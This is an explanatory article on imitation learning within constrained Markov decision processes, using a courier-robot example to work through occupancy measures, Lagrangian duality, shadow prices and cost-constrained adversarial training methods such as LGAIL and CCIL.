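# Imitation learning within constrained Markov decision processes

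## Imitating an expert while keeping expected cost under a budget

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It is useful because, as Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), people can often easily demonstrate a behaviour that they would struggle to score with a formula. In the variant described here, the learner should behave as much like the expert as it can while keeping its own expected cost under a stated budget. The cost might be the number of collisions, litres of fuel used or seconds spent in a danger zone.

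Suppose a courier company trains a delivery robot on recordings of its best driver, who is quick partly because most trips cut through a loading yard full of forklifts. Nothing in the recordings marks the yard as dangerous, so a good imitator learns to cut through it as well as to brake smoothly and park tidily. The company wants the robot to copy the braking and parking but use the yard much less often. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, give similar cases: a delivery vehicle whose route depends on how much fuel is left, and a racing car that should copy an expert's speed but stay on the track and clear of other cars. The idea of a stated limit has become common in robotics generally. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, define safety as keeping risks within stated limits while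 a robot learns and while it works.

### Costs, budgets and feasible policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s (for a robot, its position, speed and surroundings), the learner takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function scores each pair of state and action, and the learner usually aims to maximize its total reward. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, weights step t by γᵗ, so that totals over an endless future stay finite and earlier steps count more than later ones.

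A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s,a) and a limit on its expected total. Write the expected total cost of a policy as

C(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where the expectation averages over everything random in the world and in the policy. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ b, and b is the cost budget. There may be several costs, each with its own budget. The standard reference for the framework is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which Routledge publishes.

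Most cost functions in current use are simple. In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), an agent incurs a cost of 1 when it hits an obstacle, breaks a speed limit, leaves a permitted region or touches the ground with the wrong limb. Above a threshold height, it also incurs a cost that increases with height. Yes-or-no costs have the advantage that a person can choose a sensible budget for them. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the expected total of such a cost is the share of (discounted) time the agent spends in the penalized behavior, multiplied by a constant, which is 1/(1−γ) over an infinite horizon. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 100, so "in the yard at most 1% of the time" becomes a budget of b = 1.

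Because the budget limits average cost, the best feasible policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a trip through the yard costs 10 (ten seconds among the forklifts, ignoring discounting), the detour costs nothing, and the budget is 4. Always cutting through exceeds the budget and never doing so uses none of it, but cutting through on 40% of trips uses it exactly. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but Roy and colleagues, following Altman, point out that this is no longer guaranteed when there are cost limits.

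### The occupancy measure

Most of the theory becomes easier if one stops thinking about policies directly and counts visits. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

The entries of π's discounted occupancy measure sum to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the measure by 1−γ turns it into a probability distribution, which *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) describes as the density of the state-action pairs an agent experiences under π.

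Expected cost is linear in this object. The derivation, which *An Alternating Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) sets out for rewards, takes two lines. The expected cost at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair at step t times the cost of the pair. Add these up over time with weights γᵗ, swap the order of the two sums, and the sum over time is exactly ρ_π(s,a). So

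C(π) = Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

If the cost is 1 per second in the yard, C(π) is the discounted time spent there. Expected cost is generally not linear in the policy, because changing the action at one junction changes which junctions come next.

Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The entries must be non-negative, and they must balance: for every state s, total visits to s equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the arrivals from elsewhere,

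Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), the last sum running over all s′ and a′.

These conditions are also linear. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an earlier theorem to show that valid measures and policies match one to one. Given a valid ρ, the policy behind it is π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′): of all the visits to s, the fraction on which the agent took a. (In a state that the policy never reaches the fraction is undefined, but there the choice of action makes no difference to anything.)

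So one can search over occupancy measures instead of policies without loss of generality. The valid measures form a convex polytope, and a cost budget adds one linear constraint. However, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) notes that checking the balance equations requires a model of the environment's dynamics and is slow even with one. Practical methods estimate the measure by running the policy and observing which states and actions it visits.

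### Imitation without a budget

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to imitate an expert. It treats the expert's action in each recorded state as the right answer and fits a policy by supervised learning, so the robot does not have to drive during training.

Behavioral cloning's well-known weakness is compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, because one mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and errs again. They show that for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including a safety cost, the clone's expected total is at most the expert's plus T²ε. For a trip of 100 steps and an expert whose expected cost is 2, a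 clone with an error rate of one in a thousand has a guarantee of 2 + 10 = 12. If the budget is 5, the expert is comfortably within it, but the guarantee doesn't show that the clone is. Some problems attain the quadratic growth, so a better proof would not remove it.

Foster and colleagues later studied cloning that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, assuming that the learner's class of policies contains the expert. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon. With a deterministic expert and rewards at every step, the loss grows linearly with the horizon, not quadratically. In their tests on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the gap between clone and expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

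The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) contains lower bounds under which error grows exponentially with the horizon, and longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains why this is consistent with the favourable analysis, which requires the learner to be close to the expert in a sense that is unattainable with continuous actions. The walker also has continuous actions and did fine, so exponential error growth is possible but not inevitable. Even so, a company that operates forklifts would probably not want to rely on avoiding it.

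Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, attacks the problem by letting the learner act. It compares whole patterns of visits and so penalises the learner for drifting into places the expert avoids. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it produces.
2. Update a discriminator, a network D(s,a) between 0 and 1, so that it gives high values to the learner's pairs and low values to the expert's.
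3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning with −log D(s,a) as the reward, in a step small enough that the policy does not change too much at once.

When the discriminator can do no better than guess, the two occupancy measures coincide. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a 3D humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. Cloning did better on one task, an arm reaching for a target, where it needed less expert data. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

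Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly also has the same expected cost as the expert under every cost function.

### Three measures of difference

Closeness to the expert is measured by a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The choice of divergence affects what the learner does when it cannot match the expert perfectly.

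- Forward KL, or KL(expert to learner), is large when the expert often does things that the learner rarely does.
- Reverse KL, or KL(learner to expert), is large when the learner often does things that the expert rarely does.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of the two with their average and treats them alike.

Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their occupancy measures. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) both derive these results. The second paper adds that learners trained with forward KL tend to cover everything the expert does, while those trained with reverse KL tend to settle on one of the expert's behaviours.

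Covering everything the expert does can be dangerous. If an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a simple policy that has to cover both will put much of its probability in the middle, where the obstacle is. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often prefer reverse KL for this sort of reason. But the argument assumes that the expert's most common behaviour is safe. A reverse-KL learner that has to choose a single route from the courier's recordings would most likely choose the yard. Papadopoulos and Vouros also mention a practical difference. One can minimise forward KL between policies using recorded actions alone, while reverse KL requires the expert's own probabilities, which the learner does not have and must estimate.

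### The problem stated

With a divergence D chosen, and ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, the problem is:

minimise D(ρ_π, ρ_E) over policies π, subject to Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ b.

The demonstrations alone specify the task, without a reward function, and the cost function and budget specify the constraint. The problem has a solution only if the budget is feasible, meaning that at least one policy meets it.

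If the expert's expected cost is within the budget, the ideal policy is the expert's own, with or without the constraint. The constraint can still matter in training, because an imperfect copy may cost more than the expert. If the expert is over budget, the learner has to depart from the expert's policy somewhere (a later section covers where). In the simplest version of the courier example, the driver takes the yard on 80% of trips, for an expected cost of 8 against a budget of 4. Every divergence above grows as the robot's share of yard trips falls further below 80%, so the closest feasible policy takes the yard on 40% of trips, for an expected cost of exactly 4.

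### Why the cost is a constraint and not one more reward term

Engineers usually think first of replacing the constraint with a penalty, minimising D + w·C(π) for a chosen weight w. The weight that meets a given budget is hard to guess and depends on the expert. At the courier's fork, using forward KL on the choice of route with natural logarithms, a weight of 0.1 gives a robot that takes the yard on 55% of trips, at a cost of 5.5 seconds. A weight of 0.3 gives 24% and about 2.4 seconds. Meeting the budget of 4 seconds exactly requires a weight of one sixth. If the company records a different driver, who takes the yard on 60% of trips, that same weight gives a cost of 2.7 seconds, so the robot avoids the yard more than the budget requires. A budget of 4 seconds means the same thing for both drivers.

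Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. They concede that a correct weight exists when the problem is convex and standard conditions hold. This applies to imitation under a budget when the problem is written in terms of occupancy measures, and methods that adjust the weight during training (the Lagrange multiplier of the next section) depend on it. But the problem is not convex in a neural network's parameters, so the guarantee does not carry over to them. Ramirez and colleagues show how a fixed weight can fail with the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but minimising cos x + w sin x always leads to either x = π/2, which breaks the limit, or x = 0, which is stricter than the limit requires.

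Even where a good penalty weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each guess requires a training run. Roy and colleagues trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, then added requirements to stay off lava and to not run out of energy, each 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. Many weights worked for the marker alone. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 runs produced a character that met both and still reached the goal, and with three, none of 343 runs succeeded. An experienced engineer would do better than this coarse grid, but success clearly became rarer with each added requirement.

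Adversarial imitation makes the weight on cost even harder to tune because the imitation reward comes from a discriminator that changes every round. The same weight therefore makes the policy cautious to a different degree early in training than late.

Ramirez and colleagues also raise a concern about honesty. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a budget from 4 to 6 is a visible decision that somebody can object to. This seems to me their most durable argument, since it would hold even if tuning were easy.

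A weighted sum is appropriate if the company merely prefers less time in the yard and would trade it against speed. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such cases from their criticism of penalties, along with classical penalty methods, which penalize only the excess over the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), however, classical methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients to enforce the limit, and large coefficients make the gradients noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

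### What each version takes as known

The statement above assumes that the learner can observe its cost and is given the budget b. Published methods differ on both points, and some are also given the reward. Shao and colleagues place their method, CCIL, between two others. Lagrangian GAIL (LGAIL; Cheng and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known cost function and budget, while inverse constrained learning (e.g. Malik and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known reward and infers the constraint from what the expert avoids. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also treats the cost function and limit as unknown, and learns them from preferences. SCOPIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) is given the reward but no cost, and instead limits divergence from an expert that satisfies the constraints. Offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting,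 may be given no cost, budget or reward.

| Version | Cost function | Budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGAIL | known | known | unknown |
| CCIL | known | the expert's own expected cost | unknown |
| Inverse constrained learning | inferred from the expert | inferred with the cost | known |
| Preference-based constraint inference | inferred from preferences | inferred with the cost | known |
| SCOPIL | never revealed | none; a limit on divergence instead | known |
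| Offline methods | may be unlabelled | may be missing | may be missing |

The difference between LGAIL and CCIL looks small in the table but matters a lot in the yard. CCIL takes its budget from the expert, so the expert can never exceed it, and a robot trained with CCIL on the courier's recordings would be allowed to spend 8 seconds per trip among the forklifts. That is reasonable if the driver was already obeying an unwritten limit, but if the driver was simply taking a risk, the company has to set the 4-second budget itself.

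## The Lagrangian: replacing the budget with a learned penalty weight

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum of divergence and cost but treats the weight as a second unknown and solves for it together with the policy. For a policy with occupancy measure ρ, the Lagrangian is

L(ρ, λ) = D(ρ, ρ_E) + λ (C(ρ) − b), with λ ≥ 0,

where C(ρ) is the policy's expected cost and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Subtracting b makes no difference to which policy is best at a given λ. It matters for choosing λ, because the bracket is positive exactly when the policy is over budget.

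Now hold the policy fixed and ask how large L can become as λ varies. If the policy is over budget, L has no upper limit. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the largest value, which is just the divergence. It follows that

min over ρ of ( max over λ ≥ 0 of L(ρ, λ) )

is the original problem in another form, since the infinite value rules out every infeasible policy. One can read it as a game in which one player picks the policy to make L small and the other picks λ to make it large.

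In practice, it is more convenient to reverse the order by picking λ, finding the best policy for it without a budget constraint, and then adjusting λ. The dual function g(λ) is the smallest value of L(ρ, λ) over all ρ. For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) never exceeds the minimum divergence in the original problem, because the best feasible policy has L no greater than its divergence. The dual function is also concave, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in λ, so a search over λ can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. The maximum of g may still be lower than the minimum divergence in the original problem, and the difference is the duality gap.

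### Why the gap closes

The gap closes if the problem is convex and some policy has a constraint cost strictly below the budget. But the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. For example, a robot might reach the yard only by turning left at two junctions in a row. Policy A turns left and then right. Policy B turns right at the first junction, and would turn left at the second but never gets there. Neither enters the yard, so both have zero constraint cost. If we average their action probabilities, the robot turns left half the time at each junction, so it enters the yard on a quarter of its trips. If we average their occupancy measures instead, the result describes a robot that follows A on half its trips and B on the rest, and so never enters the yard.

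*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls this property hidden convexity and lists imitation by KL divergence as an example. The cost and the balance equations are linear, so the problem is convex if the divergence is. KL is convex in both directions, and so is Jensen-Shannon, which is an average of two KL terms. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) covers the general class of such problems, with a convex objective and convex constraints on the occupancy measure.

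The assumption that there is room in the budget is Slater's condition, which requires some policy π to be strictly under budget, with C(π) < b. That policy's divergence from the expert must also be finite. To show that the two assumptions give strong duality, meaning a gap of zero, let v(b) be the smallest divergence that any policy can achieve with budget b.

1. The curve v never rises as b increases, since a larger budget permits everything a smaller one did.
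2. The curve is convex. Take the best measures for two budgets and mix them half and half. The mixture is a valid measure, its cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its divergence is at most the average of the two divergences.
3. A convex curve has a straight line that touches it at b and nowhere lies above it. Call the slope of this line −λ*. Slater's condition keeps b away from the left-hand end of the curve, where the only such line might be vertical.
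4. A policy with cost C(ρ) has a divergence of at least v(C(ρ)), and so at least v(b) − λ*(C(ρ) − b). Move the last term to the other side and this becomes L(ρ, λ*) ≥ v(b), for every ρ. So g(λ*) is at least v(b), and since g can't exceed v(b), the two are equal.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same approach to prove strong duality for problems that maximise a reward under constraints.

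If ρ* is the best feasible measure, then v(b) = g(λ*) ≤ L(ρ*, λ*) = v(b) + λ*(C(ρ*) − b) ≤ v(b). The chain begins and ends with v(b), so all its terms are equal and λ*(C(ρ*) − b) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the multiplier is zero or the policy uses exactly the full budget.

### What the multiplier measures

Since −λ* is the slope of v, λ* is the reduction in divergence per unit of extra budget. In the courier problem with forward KL and a budget of 4 seconds, the penalty weight of one sixth was λ*. Raising the budget to 4.1 seconds would lower the divergence by about 0.016, close to 0.1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.017. Economists call λ* a shadow price. When there are several budgets, their shadow prices show which one limits imitation most per unit of cost. But shadow prices are measured in units of divergence, so multipliers from training runs that use different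 divergences are not comparable.

If the budget is at least the expert's own cost, a larger budget could not improve on copying the expert exactly, so λ* = 0. The method of Shao and colleagues uses a budget exactly equal to the expert's cost, so its multiplier matters only while the copy is imperfect.

If the budget is below the expert's cost but still achievable, λ* is positive. If λ* were zero, strong duality would imply that some feasible policy has zero divergence, but only the expert's measure has zero divergence, and its cost exceeds the budget. By complementary slackness, the learner's cost then equals the budget.

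If the budget is below the lowest cost any policy can achieve, the problem has no solution. Every policy exceeds the budget by at least some amount δ > 0, so g(λ) is at least λδ and grows without bound as λ increases. A multiplier that keeps rising is therefore a sign of an impossible budget, although it also rises for a while if the policy is slow to learn.

### Two routes, worked through

Count the courier's costs in trips instead of seconds, so that the yard costs 1 and the detour 0. The driver takes the yard with probability 0.8. If the robot takes it with probability p, its expected cost is p, and with reverse KL the Lagrangian is

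L(p, λ) = p log(p / 0.8) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.2) + λ (p − b).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives log(p / (1 − p)) = log 4 − λ, or

p / (1 − p) = 4 exp(−λ).

The driver's odds on the yard are 4 to 1, and a multiplier of λ divides them by e^λ. A budget of 0.2 requires odds of 1 to 4, which is a sixteenth of the driver's odds, so λ* = log 16, or about 2.77.

| Budget b | λ* | Divergence from the driver |
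|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 2.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 4.33 | 1.34 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.61 |

The dual function for this problem is g(λ) = −log(0.2 + 0.8 exp(−λ)) − λb. With b = 0.2, its maximum is 0.83, at λ = 2.77. This equals the divergence in the table, so there is no duality gap.

At small budgets, each halving of the budget adds about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) to the multiplier. A policy that never enters the yard meets a budget of zero, and its divergence is finite. But no finite λ produces that policy, because 4 exp(−λ) is never zero. Slater's condition fails at a zero budget because no policy has a cost below zero, and the line in step 3 is vertical.

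The method also fails if the driver took the yard on every trip, because the odds then start at infinity and no multiplier can bring them down. Reverse KL is infinite for any policy that does something the expert never did, so the policy that satisfies Slater's condition needs a finite divergence as well as a low cost. A later section on over-budget experts covers how the divergences differ when there are more than two routes.

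### Trips with many decisions

If there are several routes but still only one choice, the same calculation multiplies the driver's probability of each route by exp(−λ × cost) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Doing this to whole trips can give the wrong action probabilities, if we multiply the probability of each possible trajectory under the driver's policy by exp(−λ × total cost), rescale, and read off the action probabilities from the result.

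Levine (2018) shows in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that, for the equivalent problem with rewards, this reweighting is exact when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the reweighting makes both bad decisions and unfavourable transitions less probable. The resulting policy is right for an agent with some influence over those transitions, and Levine describes its behaviour as risk-seeking.

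In the courier example, this can leave the robot far over budget. Suppose crossing the yard costs nothing on the half of days when it is empty and 2 on the half when it is busy. The robot can't tell which before it enters, so a crossing still costs 1 on average. With λ = 2.77, reweighting leaves "yard, empty" at its original weight of 0.4, cuts "yard, busy" from 0.4 to 0.0016 and leaves the detour at 0.2. After rescaling, the robot enters the yard on 67% of trips. Its expected cost is 0.005 under the reweighted probabilities, but its real expected cost is 0.67, more than three times the budget of 0.2. Raising λ further can't bring the share of trips through the yard below two thirds, because the empty yard keeps its weight of 0.4 against the detour's 0.2.

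Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the action probabilities change. For imitation, this means minimising the expected discounted total of

log( π(a|s) / π_E(a|s) ) + λ c(s,a),

in which the first term is a per-step version of reverse KL. The solution satisfies three equations:

Q(s,a) = λ c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over s′

V(s) = −log Σ π_E(a|s) exp(−Q(s,a)), summed over a

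π(a|s) = π_E(a|s) exp(V(s) − Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the expected future penalty after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the same quantity before the learner chooses an action. The second line takes a softened minimum over actions, which favours actions with low expected penalty but starts from the expert's probabilities. An ordinary Bellman equation, the standard recursion for finding an optimal policy, would use a plain minimum there. The first line takes a plain average over the random outcomes of an action. Reweighting whole trajectories would replace that average with −log of the average of exp(−V), which one very good outcome can dominate. With the plain average, entering the half-busy yard has Q = λ, and the robot goes in on 20% of trips, as the budget requires.

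*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the problem and the remedy. It adds that repeated substitution converges at the same rate for softened equations of this kind as for the ordinary Bellman equation.

The duality argument carries over to this multi-step version only if the per-step KL is convex in the occupancy measure. This convexity isn't obvious, because the KL compares action probabilities, which are ratios of occupancies, but Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove it in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They also derive the softened Bellman equation for average rewards as the dual of a convex problem over occupancy measures, and note that the theory extends to the discounted case.

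Reverse KL between occupancy measures is stricter than the per-step version because it equals the average per-step KL plus a term for any difference in how often the learner and the expert visit each state. Its solution is also an exponential reweighting, but of the expert's visits to each state-action pair rather than only the expert's choice of action in each state.

### Why a fixed reward is all or nothing

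The two-route robot settles at 20% because KL is curved. Suppose the company had instead represented the driver's preferences by a fixed reward of 2 for the yard and 0 for the detour. At a given λ, the robot then maximises p(2 − λ). It always takes the yard when λ is below 2, never takes it when λ is above 2, and does equally well with any p when λ is exactly 2. For a budget of 0.2, the correct multiplier is λ* = 2 and there is no duality gap, but the multiplier alone doesn't determine that the robot should take the yard on 20% of trips.

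This weakens the inference, set out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that given strong duality, a constrained problem looks no harder than an ordinary one apart from the search for the right multiplier. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run at λ = 2 could return any policy, including one that takes the yard every time. Zahavy and colleagues explain more generally that an ordinary problem always has a deterministic solution, so no fixed reward can single out a policy that needs to be random.

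A strictly convex divergence removes the ambiguity. Each λ then has exactly one best occupancy measure, ρ_λ, which changes smoothly with λ. The dual function has no kinks, and its slope at λ is C(ρ_λ) − b. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add an entropy term to a reward-based problem for this purpose, because without it the best policy at a given multiplier may not be unique. If the slope is positive, the best policy at the current λ is over budget, so λ is too low (a later section covers the updates to λ).

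Ho and Ermon rely on the same uniqueness in their analysis of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from an expert's behaviour. They show that the inferred costs are Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, for the constraint that the learner visit the pair as often as the expert does. Because the objective includes a strictly concave entropy term, optimizing with these multipliers recovers the expert's occupancy measure and no other.

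The measure of closeness needs to be strictly convex. If the company used the plain difference |p − 0.8|, any λ below 1 would leave the robot at 80% and any λ above 1 would send it to zero. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon are strictly convex only over the pairs that the expert visited. They give the same value whichever unvisited pairs the robot chooses, so the choice between those pairs can again be all or nothing.

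Adversarial methods have a version of the problem even with a well-behaved divergence. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite a convex objective as a maximum over reward functions, so that at each moment the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single combined cost. In the two-route example with b = 0.2, the final imitation reward favours the yard by 2.77 and the multiplier penalises it by 2.77, so a robot trained from scratch on this fixed combination would be indifferent between the routes. The reward has to keep responding to the policy during training. Even then, Zahavy and colleagues prove their guarantee for the average of the policies from all rounds, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

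### What neural-network policies lose

Everything so far assumes that the learner can produce any valid occupancy measure. A neural network can produce only the measures its parameters allow, and a mixture of two such measures may not be one of them. If it isn't, step 2 of the duality argument fails.

An extreme case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the robot's network is so limited that it can only copy the driver exactly, entering the yard on 80% of trips, or never enter the yard. If the budget is 0.4, only the second policy is feasible, and its reverse KL is 1.61. The dual function peaks at λ = 2.01 with a value of 0.80, half the true optimum. Training with λ just below 2.01 produces a robot that is far over budget, while training with λ just above it produces one that uses none of its budget.

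Real networks are much more flexible than this, and Paternain and colleagues bound what they lose. Suppose that for any policy the network can find one whose action probabilities in every state differ from it by no more than ε in total. Then the best value of the dual problem for the network is within

(B₀ + Λ B) × ε / (1 − γ)

of the true optimum, where B₀ limits the size of the main reward, B limits the size of the constrained quantities, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, both limits equal to 1 and a single multiplier of 3, the loss is at most 4, when the total reward could be as large as 100. The bound gets worse as the multiplier grows, so tight budgets demand more accurate networks. It is also a result about rewards of limited size. Extending it to imitation would require a divergence that doesn't change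 too steeply, and reverse KL changes very steeply wherever the expert's probabilities are close to zero.

Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on a problem much like the courier's. An agent in a grid world had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. They then made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew with the coarseness, and at the coarsest settings the agent could not learn a successful policy.

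They acknowledge that ordinary networks are far from meeting the theorem's assumption. Most networks for continuous control output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. No such network can represent "steer left half the time and right half the time", however many parameters it has, so a larger network doesn't necessarily reduce ε.

The zero duality gap also depends on having a single transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must perform well and stay within their constraints under the worst of a range of transition probabilities. Its worked example has a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range narrows to a single model. If a company wants its robot to respect the yard budget however busy the forklifts are, it therefore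 cannot assume that some multiplier will produce the best such policy.

Paternain and colleagues' convergence guarantee for training assumes that the reinforcement learning step comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every multiplier, and that distance carries over into the final error. Engineers usually can't measure this distance for a large network, but they can measure the policy's cost. A stable multiplier and a cost near the budget therefore show that the constraint is roughly satisfied, but not that the imitation is as good as the budget allows.

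## The adversarial training loop with a cost term

In the two-route example, a formula gave the best policy for each multiplier. No such formula exists for a robot that steers with a neural network, so training has to adjust the policy and the multiplier in many small steps. LGAIL and CCIL both do this by adding a cost term to GAIL. *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023; first submitted in 2021) describes LGAIL, which enforces a cost limit that the user sets. CCIL, from Shao and colleagues, uses the expert's average cost as the limit.

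CCIL looks for a saddle point, minimising over the policy π and maximising over the discriminator D and the multiplier λ ≥ 0, of

E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] + λ (C(π) − C(π_E)) − β H(π).

Here E_π averages over the learner's state-action pairs and E_E over the expert's. The first two terms come from GAIL, and with an optimal discriminator their sum increases with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and β is its weight. The version of LGAIL that Shao and colleagues ran for comparison replaces CCIL's C(π_E) with the prescribed limit b, and its training loop is otherwise much the same.

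### Rollouts and the discriminator

Each round starts with a rollout, in which the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps and the learner records the state, action and cost at each step. CCIL also averages the total cost per episode to get J_k, the measured cost in round k. If the rollouts come from an older version of the policy, the rest of the round corrects mistakes that the current version may no longer make.

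Collecting episodes in parallel biases the measured cost, because an episode that ends early in a crash reaches the learner sooner than an uneventful one. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) bounds this bias for a method that trains teams of agents on a given reward. With W machines and a maximum cost of C_max per episode, the expected bias totals at most 2(W − 1)C_max over all of training, so its average per round shrinks towards zero as training continues.

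The learner then improves the discriminator's parameters ω by gradient ascent:

ω ← ω + α_ω ∇ ( average of log D over the learner's pairs + average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs )

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). The policy's reward, −log D, is therefore large wherever the expert goes much more often than the learner.

A discriminator that lags behind the policy rewards the learner for corrections it has already made. If the robot used to brake too late and has since corrected this, it still earns extra reward for braking earlier, so it starts to brake too early. The 2024 pseudocode for CCIL updates the policy before the discriminator, which creates a lag of one round. *Cost Constrained Imitation Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, trains the discriminator first.

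A discriminator that learns too fast causes a different problem. The reward −log D is 0.7 at D = 0.5, but 4.6 at D = 0.01 and 9.2 at D = 0.0001, so a few very expert-looking pairs can dominate an update. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), which labels the discriminator's outputs the other way round, attributes unstable learning in GAIL to this sharp growth and describes a remedy called CREDO, which clips the reward for outlying outputs. The problem is worse with a cost term, because a multiplier that balanced rewards of around 1 is much too small when some of them jump to 9.

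### Two critics

The reward and cost of a single step aren't enough to judge an action, since a turn towards the yard costs nothing until the robot meets the forklifts. CCIL therefore trains two critics. The reward critic V_r(s) predicts how much discounted reward is still to come from state s, and the cost critic V_c(s) does the same for cost. Training fits them to estimates R̂ and Ĉ of these totals from the rollout, by minimising

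average of (V_r(s_t) − R̂_t)² and average of (V_c(s_t) − Ĉ_t)².

The next step needs advantages, which measure how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. CCIL calculates them by generalised advantage estimation. For cost, the formulas are

δ_t = c_t + γ V_c(s_{t+1}) − V_c(s_t)

A_c(s_t,a_t) = δ_t + γκ δ_{t+1} + (γκ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The quantity δ_t is how much costlier step t was than the critic predicted, and κ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on later recorded steps rather than on the critic. The reward advantage A_r has the same form, with −log D in place of the cost.

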